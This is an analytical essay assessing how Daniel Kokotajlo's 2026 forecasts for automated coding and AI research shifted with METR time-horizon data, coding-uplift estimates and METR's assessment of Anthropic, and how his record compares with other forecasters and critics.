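| 16 August | AC: mid-2028 to November 2027 | Three ways of extrapolating gave similar dates |
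| 10 November | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): end of 2028 to some time in 2027 | METR estimated that AI was greatly speeding up Anthropic's research |

### April: time horizons kept growing

In April the AI Futures Project still forecast the AC by extending METR's trend to the time horizon an AC would need. Kokotajlo changed two of the inputs, cutting his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the required horizon from three years of work to one.

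At the end of January, METR had released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its measurements that added long tasks and removed some flawed ones. The resulting trend was steeper. The analysis *METR Time Horizons* estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. The newly tested models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, also followed the faster trend.

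As a simplified example of how much each change matters, suppose an AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour and every doubling of that horizon takes equally long.

| Doubling time | Horizon needed | Doublings | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 12.6 | 69 months |
| 4 months | 3 years | 12.6 | 50 months |
| 4 months | 1 year | 11 | 44 months |

The faster doubling shortens the timeline by 19 months, and the lower threshold shortens it by only 6. Both reductions would be smaller in the full model, where later doublings take less time.

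Kokotajlo lowered the threshold because Opus 4.6 impressed him, which is a judgment about one model rather than a measurement. He had better evidence for shortening the doubling time, which matters more, though some of the reduction came from METR measuring the same progress more accurately.

By April, time horizons had met one of the two conditions Kokotajlo set in January for shortening his timelines. The other was a fourfold rise in revenue during 2026. Revenue was heading towards that, since Anthropic's was still growing about tenfold a year and its coding agent, Claude Code, had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after release. So he followed his January rule, at least for the first three months of the year.

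The project also gave some weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who kept insisting that automated research would come sooner than Kokotajlo expected. It reasoned that if nobody at these companies thought an AC possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the belief of some researchers that it was possible should count as some evidence for it. Many other researchers expected it later, and the project did not rely heavily on this argument.

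Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2029. One reader asked whether this meant even odds that by July 2029 AI could design and program a robot good enough to win a university competition, if people did the physical work. The team said yes. This answer is more useful than another definition of AGI because anyone will be able to check it.

### August: extrapolating uplift

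By August the group trusted time horizons less. Nobody knew what horizon an AC would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters who disagreed about how sharply the trend would bend upwards also got very different dates. Lifland and colleagues therefore added two other methods, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift, the trend Kokotajlo had wanted to use in January.

Uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to programmers' speed, so the method tracks uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds. It assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2x in August 2026, that the added part doubled every five months, and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20x. The added part therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

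wait = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Wait | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.2x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Uplift is now 4x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Added part doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
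| Added part doubles every 7 months | 30 months | February 2029 |
| AC needs 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |

The last row shows the method's great advantage. Lifland and Kokotajlo had once disagreed by more than five doublings about the time horizon an AC would need, whereas raising the required uplift from 20x to 32x, the full model's median, adds less than one doubling.

#### How well anyone knows the inputs

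The inputs for current uplift and its growth are much harder to measure. Kokotajlo took 1.04x, from a study METR (2026) described in February, as a rough lower bound for current uplift. METR considered the result unreliable. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably removed those whom AI helped most. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not time people properly when they ran several AI agents at once.

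At the other extreme, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4x in April. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people are bad at estimating their own uplift. Kokotajlo's 2x falls between the two extremes and is close to Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for AI research work as a whole.

He relied more on the staff surveys for the growth rate. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because one model, Claude Mythos Preview, had arrived ahead of the long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

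Lifland and colleagues argued that exaggeration by staff need not distort the growth rate. If people always report three times the true gain, the error cancels out when one survey is divided by another. This holds if the exaggeration stays constant, but enthusiasm for coding agents rose a great deal in those months, and the exaggeration may have risen with it.

A survey by METR (2026) gives slower growth than Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, so the gain from AI rose from 0.3 to 1, doubling about every seven months. They expected a multiplier of only 2.5 by March 2027, which would mean a doubling time of 20 months and an AC in the 2030s. The survey covers the value of all their work rather than their coding speed, so its results can't directly replace Kokotajlo's input, but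 they do show that he chose the five-month figure rather than measuring it.

#### From May 2028 to November 2027

Kokotajlo's published median was six months earlier than this calculation's result. In the full model, the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more coding tasks, and AI's help with research speeds up everything else. The model combines the uplift method with revenue and time horizons, using weights that each forecaster chose. Kokotajlo adopted its date but moved it a month earlier because the August grading of *AI 2027* pointed to mid-2027.

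His 80% range ran from January 2027 to April 2030. He had narrowed it slightly because he was struck that all three methods gave basically the same date "independently". They were less independent than that suggests, because he chose the inputs for all of them and all three used the same projection of how fast AI's general ability would grow. The group said it had tried not to look at results while choosing inputs but might still have favoured numbers that confirmed its existing views.

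The August forecasts also introduced the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown by governments, for example. The group's earlier documents had implied that its dates allowed for such slowdowns, but the forecasters had not thought much about it, and some had assumed there would be none. The new assumption could therefore account for part of any difference between an August date and an older one.

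It will also make the forecasts harder to grade. If governments or companies hold AI back, a missed date will not count against Kokotajlo, and people may disagree about whether a given delay was deliberate. The group wants a slowdown. *AI 2040*, which it published shortly before the August update, is a policy proposal, not a new date for AGI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for the industry to slow down in an essay on 12 September (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

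### November: METR's estimate from inside Anthropic

The main evidence behind the November forecast was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic had invited METR to study whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the study, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

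METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

The public evidence for the doubling is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. It had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, pointed out that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.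 Possible reasons are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Readers cannot check the most important step because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that the redactions covered METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, added that Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz took the redactions to mean that the hidden case was stronger than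 the public one. That may be so, but METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

#### What follows at 1.3x, 2x and 3x

Lifland and colleagues estimated that METR's findings implied a 1.7x speed-up due to AI. A simple calculation gives about the same number. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it multiplies the pace by 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74. The table shows the results for other values, and the results if AI accounts for only half of the acceleration.

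| Anthropic's pace compared with before | Due to AI, at 80% | Due to AI, at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.2x | 1.1x |
| 1.4x (all developers' models) | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 2x | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| 3x | 2.4x | 1.7x |

At 1.7x, reality is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, whose fictional company reaches that speed around April 2027, but at 1.2x it is well behind. In the scenario, AI makes AI software progress 50% faster in early 2026, which makes overall progress about 1.25 times as fast if software accounts for half of it. At 1.2x, Anthropic in November 2026 would only just have reached where the scenario was at the start of the year.

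So "five months ahead" and "most of a year behind" are both within the range that METR said would not surprise it. The lower figure would have given Kokotajlo little reason to change his August forecast. Greenblatt, for instance, had expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to Mowshowitz.

#### How the group got to 2027

Lifland and colleagues used the 1.7x figure and several other trends to forecast when the SAR, an AI that can do AI research without people, will arrive. The forecasts again assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

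| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in how much uplift each point on the capabilities index adds | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | 2027 |
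| Growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters concluded that the SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI, the group's version of AGI, would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of even a SAR arriving by the end of 2028.

The agreement between methods is again less impressive than it looks, because most of them depend on what METR or Anthropic's employees reported about one company. Some methods leave out further acceleration from automation, so the dates they give could also be too late.

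The earliest date comes from filtering the simulations down to a small and unusual group. Fewer than 4% of the August simulations with Kokotajlo's inputs had a speed-up of 1.7x by November, and in most of those, AI's research taste had already matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026. If the model missed the speed-up because its equations were wrong, the few simulations that happened to match November's figure may still be wrong about 2027. The date also moved later when the simulations had to show a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026 as well, because that ruled out those in which AI's contribution had risen sharply within a few months.

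The group published all this five days after METR's assessment. It warned that the modelling might contain errors but thought they were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Readers have some reason to be less sure than the group, because its April 2025 models had bugs.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also worried that some people were treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

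#### The forecast of less than 4%

Most of Kokotajlo's timelines cannot be scored yet, but one forecast from August nearly can. The version of the model with his inputs, the most aggressive of the three, gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7x in November. METR's central estimates implied that the speedup in November was at least that large.

If the true figure was at least 1.7x, a forecast of 4% gets a Brier score of 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible. But with a central estimate of 1.7x, the odds are about even that the true figure was lower. On those odds the expected score is 0.46, still far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. A well-calibrated forecaster should also see 4% events happen about once in 25 tries, but that defense is weaker here because the forecast covered less than three months and the forecasters themselves describe the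 result as very unexpected.

The failure was mainly in assessing the present rather than predicting the future. METR dated the start of the acceleration to October 2025, so much of it had probably happened before the group ran the August model. At the time, Kokotajlo thought AI was making programmers about twice as fast. Cotra calculated that Anthropic's researchers had to be working about ten times as fast to explain a doubling of overall progress.

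Cotra's calculation has three steps. First, progress comes from both better methods and more training compute, so methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Second, researchers need computing power for experiments, which AI assistance does not supply. If labour and experiments matter equally in the standard Cobb-Douglas formula, research output grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to be four to nine times as productive. Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten times. Informal polls of Anthropic's staff gave 12x.

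If 10x replaces 2x in Kokotajlo's August formula, only about one more doubling remains, or five months. The change shows how much the formula's result depended on a number that outsiders could not observe, but it is not a forecast of the AC, because research work and coding are different.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause in both the model's inputs and its structure, but they called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading candidates was how the model treats coding when AI is already close to the AC milestone. Their other calculations suggest that recent gains on the capabilities index each added more uplift than the one before.

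#### Evidence for and against the reversal

Two more METR publications that month suggested rapid progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. One would expect rapid gains if the November forecast were right, but they do not show how much AI itself contributed to the improvement.

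There was also some evidence about research taste, which a SAR needs as well as coding ability. In August, Lifland and colleagues had cited preliminary, unpublished tests by P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on tasks with checkable answers.

METR's assessment of Anthropic has the same limitation. Much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica noted, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to more complex work. A company could become much faster at tasks with clear answers and still be some way from a SAR, which would also have to decide which ideas are worth pursuing.

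Tadepalli (2026), who had at first endorsed METR's findings, made the most detailed objection to the update in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in the computing power that Anthropic used for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. Tadepalli thought the growth in computing power for experiments might explain as much of the acceleration as AI's help did.

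The figure he cited supports a smaller correction. It comes from a model by Greenblatt in which doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes progress 1.24 times as fast. Dividing METR's 2x by 1.24 leaves 1.6x for everything else, close to the group's 1.7x. Experimental compute would have to have grown to considerably more than double its trend to match AI's contribution.

Tadepalli's doubts about uplift are more damaging. He calculated that if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its best models. He did not believe its researchers would accept that trade. OpenAI had asked its own staff a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's computing power, to keep using the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculated that this implies an uplift of about 1.3x and a speed-up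 in overall progress of only 1.10x to 1.12x.

The comparison understates AI's total effect, because researchers who fell back on GPT-5.2 would still have a capable assistant. Tadepalli accepted that the true uplift was higher than 1.3x. Even so, the gap between 1.3x and 12x shows that the two companies' staff surveys are weak evidence of the true uplift. People also seem less likely to answer carelessly when asked what they would give up than when asked how many times faster they feel.

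He also argued that METR's evidence concerned only AI research. Someone can accept all of METR's findings and still expect a long gap between the SAR and TED-AI if they believe AI will struggle in fields where data is scarce or success is hard to judge. This argument weakens the forecast of TED-AI before 2028 more than it weakens the SAR forecast.

Google DeepMind's progress gave Tadepalli another reason for doubt. He had not expected the company to lead because he believed Anthropic and OpenAI had better internal models to help with their research. DeepMind's new Gemini models then closed much of the gap in public models, which suggested to him that AI help with research was not yet determining which company led. He acknowledged that DeepMind's unreleased models might still be behind.

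### Whether the January revision was a mistake

By November, Kokotajlo's forecast date for AI taking over research was earlier than the date he had given in January for the automation of coding alone. The best argument that he made a mistake in January is that he published his later dates about three months after progress at Anthropic began to speed up, which METR dates to October 2025.

Some of the warning signs were available to Kokotajlo. He left his median unchanged despite having private information that he expected would move it earlier. He also thought time-horizon growth was more likely than not to slow within a year or two, but it had not slowed by April. AI company employees were already saying publicly that automated research was close. Mowshowitz argued that people who changed their minds after METR's assessment were correcting earlier failures to update, and should have made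 many of these changes months before.

His 2026 revisions also continued his earlier pattern of moving several times in a row in the same direction. His AGI median moved earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier three times in 2026. If the direction of each move were random, there would be two or fewer reversals about one time in 18. This again suggests that he responds to news too slowly, though the earlier doubts about this kind of calculation still apply.

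There is also a good case for the January revision. The new model corrected mistakes in the old ones. Those corrections would have been right whatever happened next, and it would have been poor forecasting to leave them out because the faulty model gave a date he liked. Much of the evidence that changed Kokotajlo's forecasts in 2026 did not exist in January or was not public. METR released Time Horizon 1.1 two days after the group corrected the press coverage, and the data on Anthropic's internal models came out only in November.

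A careful observer would not have recognised the speed-up for what it was either. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models rather than to AI doing research. METR also thought other causes had probably contributed to the acceleration of late 2025. Even Greenblatt, whose views Kokotajlo had followed in 2025, expected much less from AI in 2026 than METR later estimated.

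Kokotajlo's failure to act on his private information is the hardest part of the January revision to defend, because he didn't need hindsight to use it. The rest of the revision looks reasonable given the public evidence at the time, though his expectation of a slowdown has held up poorly so far.

All of this compares one of Kokotajlo's forecasts with his later ones. The AC had not arrived by November 2026. His January forecast put its arrival in late 2029, his April forecast in mid-2028 and his August forecast in November 2027. If it arrives after about March 2029, the January forecast will have been the closest of the three.

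## His record beside those of other forecasters

If the Automated Coder (AC) arrives at the end of 2027, Kokotajlo's January forecast will have placed it about two years too late. Whether that makes it a poor forecast depends on what others expected with the same information. Most comparisons are imperfect because forecasters predict different milestones and revise their dates in different months. The fairest comparison comes from a survey in which he and several hundred others answered the same questions.

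### The 2025 survey

Sage, the organisation where Spicer worked, ran the survey through its website AI Digest. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people responded (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). They predicted benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and OpenAI's own risk ratings for the end of 2025.

Epoch AI found that most respondents had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. Nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The survey therefore compares Kokotajlo mainly with people who share much of his outlook.

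| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
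| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median respondent was clearly too optimistic only on SWE-bench Verified. On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low, partly because some people thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test.

The median forecast for public concern was more than three times the result. Epoch AI was more struck by the revenue forecast, which was only about half the true figure. The survey gave respondents an out-of-date starting figure for revenue, but that explains only part of the error. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, far below the result. Respondents were also too confident about revenue. Of those who gave a range they considered 80% likely to contain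 the answer, only 58% captured the true revenue figure, compared with 87% for SWE-bench.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than the rest, but they were not more accurate. They averaged -0.014 on the benchmark questions, compared with +0.059 for people who expected it later, on a leaderboard that ran from about -6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 39% of the time.

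Respondents with later dates for AGI predicted the benchmarks just as well as those with earlier dates. This undercuts an inference in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which suggested that because respondents were about right on benchmarks, AI was, "naively", on track to reach human level around their median date of 2030. Two people can agree about next year's scores and disagree by decades about AGI if one thinks benchmarks measure little of what real work requires.

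#### Kokotajlo's result

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* kept entries private by default but let respondents appear by name on a leaderboard. Kokotajlo chose to, so his forecasts are public, although AI Digest does not publish the reasons respondents gave. Lifland stayed anonymous because he was in charge of the scoring method and deciding the results.

Kokotajlo ranked 41st of 413 survey respondents, in the top 10%. That ranking is slightly unfair to him because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the model's scores gave later respondents a large advantage on some questions. He ranked 8th among the 138 people who answered before the announcement, so 33 of the 40 people ahead of him answered after it.

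Cotra, who had expected AGI later than Kokotajlo when they debated timelines in 2023, finished third overall, ahead of him. She wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she entered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, a week before the o3 announcement, so she did not have the advantage of knowing about it. Two of Kokotajlo's colleagues, Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen, came 10th and 16th, but most or all of their lead over him may be due to o3.

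Kokotajlo did worst, relative to other forecasters, on RE-Bench, where he expected faster progress than occurred. He did well on Cybench and on public opinion. The public opinion result is a little surprising, because *AI 2027*, published a few months later, made its biggest numerical error on a similar question.

The scenario's revenue forecast was more accurate than the survey's. It projected $18 billion for the leading company, about 10% below OpenAI's actual figure, while the median survey respondent underestimated the combined revenue of three companies by 47%. However, the scenario's authors had the advantage of at least two more months of news. The scenario overestimated SWE-bench scores by more than the survey did.

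### Lifland and FutureSearch

Lifland had the same data as Kokotajlo and used the same model for much of this period, so the differences between their forecasts come mostly from judgment. FutureSearch also contributed to the April 2025 timelines supplement, using the benchmarks-and-gaps method with its own estimates. The table gives medians for coding milestones, except in the last row.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | FutureSearch |
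|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, superhuman coder (SC) | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 |
| January 2026, AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026, AC (SC for FutureSearch) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | 2031 |
| August 2026, AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | |
| November 2026, Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | 2027 | 2027 | |

Lifland's figures for January and April 2026 come from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). His December write-up gave mid-2032, a few months later than the January figure. Until November, his forecasts were always at least two years later than Kokotajlo's, and he was also much less certain. In August, Lifland and colleagues published 80% ranges for the AC that ran from January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo and from June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland. If coding is still not automated in the summer of 2030, Kokotajlo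 will have made a much worse error than Lifland.

FutureSearch was more sceptical still. In *AI 2027, 6 Months Later* (2025), it recalled predicting that the superhuman coder (SC) would take about three times as long as the other forecasters expected. Its median was November 2033, 8.6 years from April 2025. That is 2.7 times the wait implied by a median of mid-2028, which fits Kokotajlo's and Jurkovic's forecasts, but only 1.7 times the wait implied by Lifland's median of 2030.

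FutureSearch disagreed most about work with vague instructions and no ready-made tests. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* explains that developers train AI with feedback, such as whether a program passes its tests. If a task takes a person six months, producing examples of good work or checking the AI's attempts could take about as long. FutureSearch therefore allowed 18 months for AI to overcome this difficulty, while the other forecasters allowed 4.5. It also expected many AI agents to have trouble dividing up a project, and thought the cost of running AI would fall about tenfold a year rather than fiftyfold.

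In January 2026, the cautious forecasters looked better. Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to late 2029, close to Lifland's original date, and the errors in the April models had justified the extra time Lifland allowed for unknown mistakes. This supported the cautious forecasters' method more than events did, since AI had progressed faster during 2025 than any of the three April medians implied.

By November, Kokotajlo's forecast looked better than Lifland's. Lifland and colleagues all thought the SAR would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Lifland had given even odds that the AC, an easier milestone, would arrive by 2030, so he revised his view more than Kokotajlo did. If the AC arrives in December 2027, Kokotajlo's January median will have been two years too late and Lifland's a little over four. But this comparison depends on a forecast that may be wrong.

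In its October 2025 review, FutureSearch correctly identified Anthropic as the company most focused on using coding agents to speed up its own research. FutureSearch thought the case for a takeoff in 2027 was weaker because OpenAI, xAI and Meta were more interested in consumer products. METR's later findings about Anthropic suggest that one company focused on speeding up its own research may be enough for a takeoff.

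### METR's eight-parameter model

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR built a much simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model in about 15 hours. It has 8 inputs instead of 33 and does not use time horizons. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032.

In METR's model, AI can do a share *f* of the tasks in AI research, and people do the rest. AI finishes its share so quickly that only the human part takes time, so research labour becomes 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) times as productive. Automating half the tasks doubles productivity, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The share rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, but never quite reaches 100%.

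The midpoints of Kwa's input ranges roughly reproduce the result. They assume that AI could do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026 and that effective compute grows 13-fold a year, with computing power growing 2.6-fold and software becoming 5 times more efficient. Effective compute has to grow about 17-fold to raise the share of tasks from 50% to 73%. If those rates stay constant, the share reaches 50% in the summer of 2026, 90% at the start of 2029 and 99% in the autumn of 2031. The full model lets the pace of software progress change and gives a slightly later date.

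Kokotajlo's January medians were late 2029 for the AC and December 2030 for AGI. Automating 99% of AI research falls between those milestones, so his forecasts imply a date one to three years earlier than Kwa's model does. That gap overstates their disagreement, because Kwa intentionally chose cautious assumptions and put little weight on the exact date. Kwa also wrote that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it. Kwa's model is a useful check on whether Kokotajlo's conclusions depend on disputed assumptions about time horizons, but it is not independent, since Kwa adapted it from the AI Futures Model.

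Later estimates of uplift differ widely in how closely they match the model's schedule. Kokotajlo's August figure of 2x for coding would correspond to an automated share of 50% if it applied to all research work, which would be on schedule. Cotra's estimate that Anthropic's researchers were working ten times as fast in October corresponds to 90%, more than two years ahead of schedule.

### Anthropic's prediction for early 2027

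Kokotajlo has often expected AGI later than the leaders of some AI companies have. In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI," meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was then 2028. By the time OpenAI announced a goal of automating AI research by March 2028, his median had moved to about 2030.

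In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (autumn 2025), Ryan Greenblatt gave Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. Anthropic's confidence was unclear to him, since it wrote "we expect" in one place and "could emerge" in another, so he assumed it meant a probability of about 50%. He proposed counting the prediction as wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI clearly could not automate AI research, most remote white-collar work, or the remote part of other scientific research.

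He mainly argued that the prediction required progress much faster than existing trends. METR's trend implied that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at 16-hour tasks, which falls short of doing all of a company's engineering. He also expected a long tail of missing skills to delay full automation, and thought powerful AI would follow automated engineering by perhaps one to four years.

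Greenblatt wished that Anthropic had published more predictions for the intervening months, so that people could check its view sooner. He filled them in himself by compressing the *AI 2027* timeline to about 60% of its length. Kokotajlo and his co-authors deserve credit for publishing such predictions, which let critics test the forecast a year or more before its main events.

| Date | Greenblatt's path for Anthropic's view | His own expectation |
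|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Engineers work almost 3 times as fast | |
| September 2026 | Engineers work 5 times as fast | |
| December 2026 | AI does all or virtually all research engineering | Engineers work 1.75 times as fast |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | |

Greenblatt's expectation for task length has held up better than the one for research speed. He thought that by the end of 2026 AI would usually succeed at tasks of nearly a day, which is close to what agents can now do. He also estimated that making engineers ten times as fast would speed up AI progress by only about 70%. In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred the same 70% speed-up from METR's findings. By Greenblatt's conversion, that would mean Anthropic's engineers were working about ten times as fast, which is ahead of even the September point on the path he considered so unlikely. The low end of METR's range would give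 a result much closer to his expectation.

Anthropic's prediction could still prove wrong. Its deadline is seven months away, and Kokotajlo's group gave only a 35 to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. If powerful AI arrives by the middle of 2027, Anthropic's forecast will have been more accurate than Kokotajlo's and Greenblatt's. If it arrives in 2028, Kokotajlo's original median will have been the most accurate of the three.

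### Ege Erdil, from 2023 to 2026

Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has publicly disagreed with Kokotajlo for longer than most of Kokotajlo's other critics. In their 2023 dialogue with Cotra, Kokotajlo gave a median of four years, or November 2027, for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Erdil argued for timelines of several decades.

By November 2026 Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. The definitions may not match, since full automation could include physical work, but Erdil had clearly moved towards Kokotajlo. This shift is some evidence that Kokotajlo was closer to the truth in 2023. It doesn't show that four years was right, and a ten-year forecast made then might prove closer than either.

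Patel expected their November conversation to be a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both thought that even a 20% chance was high enough to need a serious plan.

They differ mainly over the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI companies have a roughly fixed supply of chips and outside data. Better AI finds ways to use these more efficiently, which produces still better AI, and the loop continues until software is many orders of magnitude more efficient. Erdil thought there was too little evidence to be confident that the loop would go that far.

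Kokotajlo replied that AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. He expected current weaknesses, such as AI's need for huge amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly after that. His overall figure requires considerable confidence in each step. For example, if there is a 75% chance that research is automated in time, and a 75% chance that this then leads to an explosion in time, the chance of both is 56%.

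The outcome will be only modest evidence about who was right. If the explosion happens before 2029, that will favour Kokotajlo's forecast over Erdil's by at least 2.5 to 1 (50% divided by 20%), and if it doesn't, that will favour Erdil's by at least 1.6 to 1 (80% divided by 50%). Erdil also made some predictions for 2027 that will be easier to check, including AI that can beat any video game on Steam (a large online shop for games) and AI that can control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

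Several other people moved in Kokotajlo's direction that month. Mowshowitz reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a risk of AI takeover within a year and that Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. They were reacting largely to the same METR assessment that had changed Kokotajlo's mind, so their agreement adds less support than independent judgments would.

### How much past success should count

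Kokotajlo says the success of his 2021 essay should count for something, but not without limit, because *AI 2027* has to get more technological changes right and so has more chances to be wrong. He told Collier that the essay had to cover only the steps from text prediction to agents. *AI 2027* adds huge organisations of cooperating AIs, AI that keeps learning as it works, completely new designs, and the intelligence explosion.

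Collier thought that such extraordinary claims needed extraordinary evidence. Kokotajlo objected that people are bad at judging which claims are extraordinary. He suggested that she compare how strange the 2021 essay would have seemed to her in 2021 with how strange *AI 2027* seemed now. He also pointed out that someone who trusted only precedent would have ruled out the Industrial Revolution. Collier answered that at almost any moment in history, a person who predicted no industrial revolution in their lifetime would have been right.

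Both points are sound. Her point supports starting with a low probability, though his is a reason not to make it so low that no realistic evidence could change it. His suggested comparison helps only people who are honest with themselves about what they would have thought in 2021.

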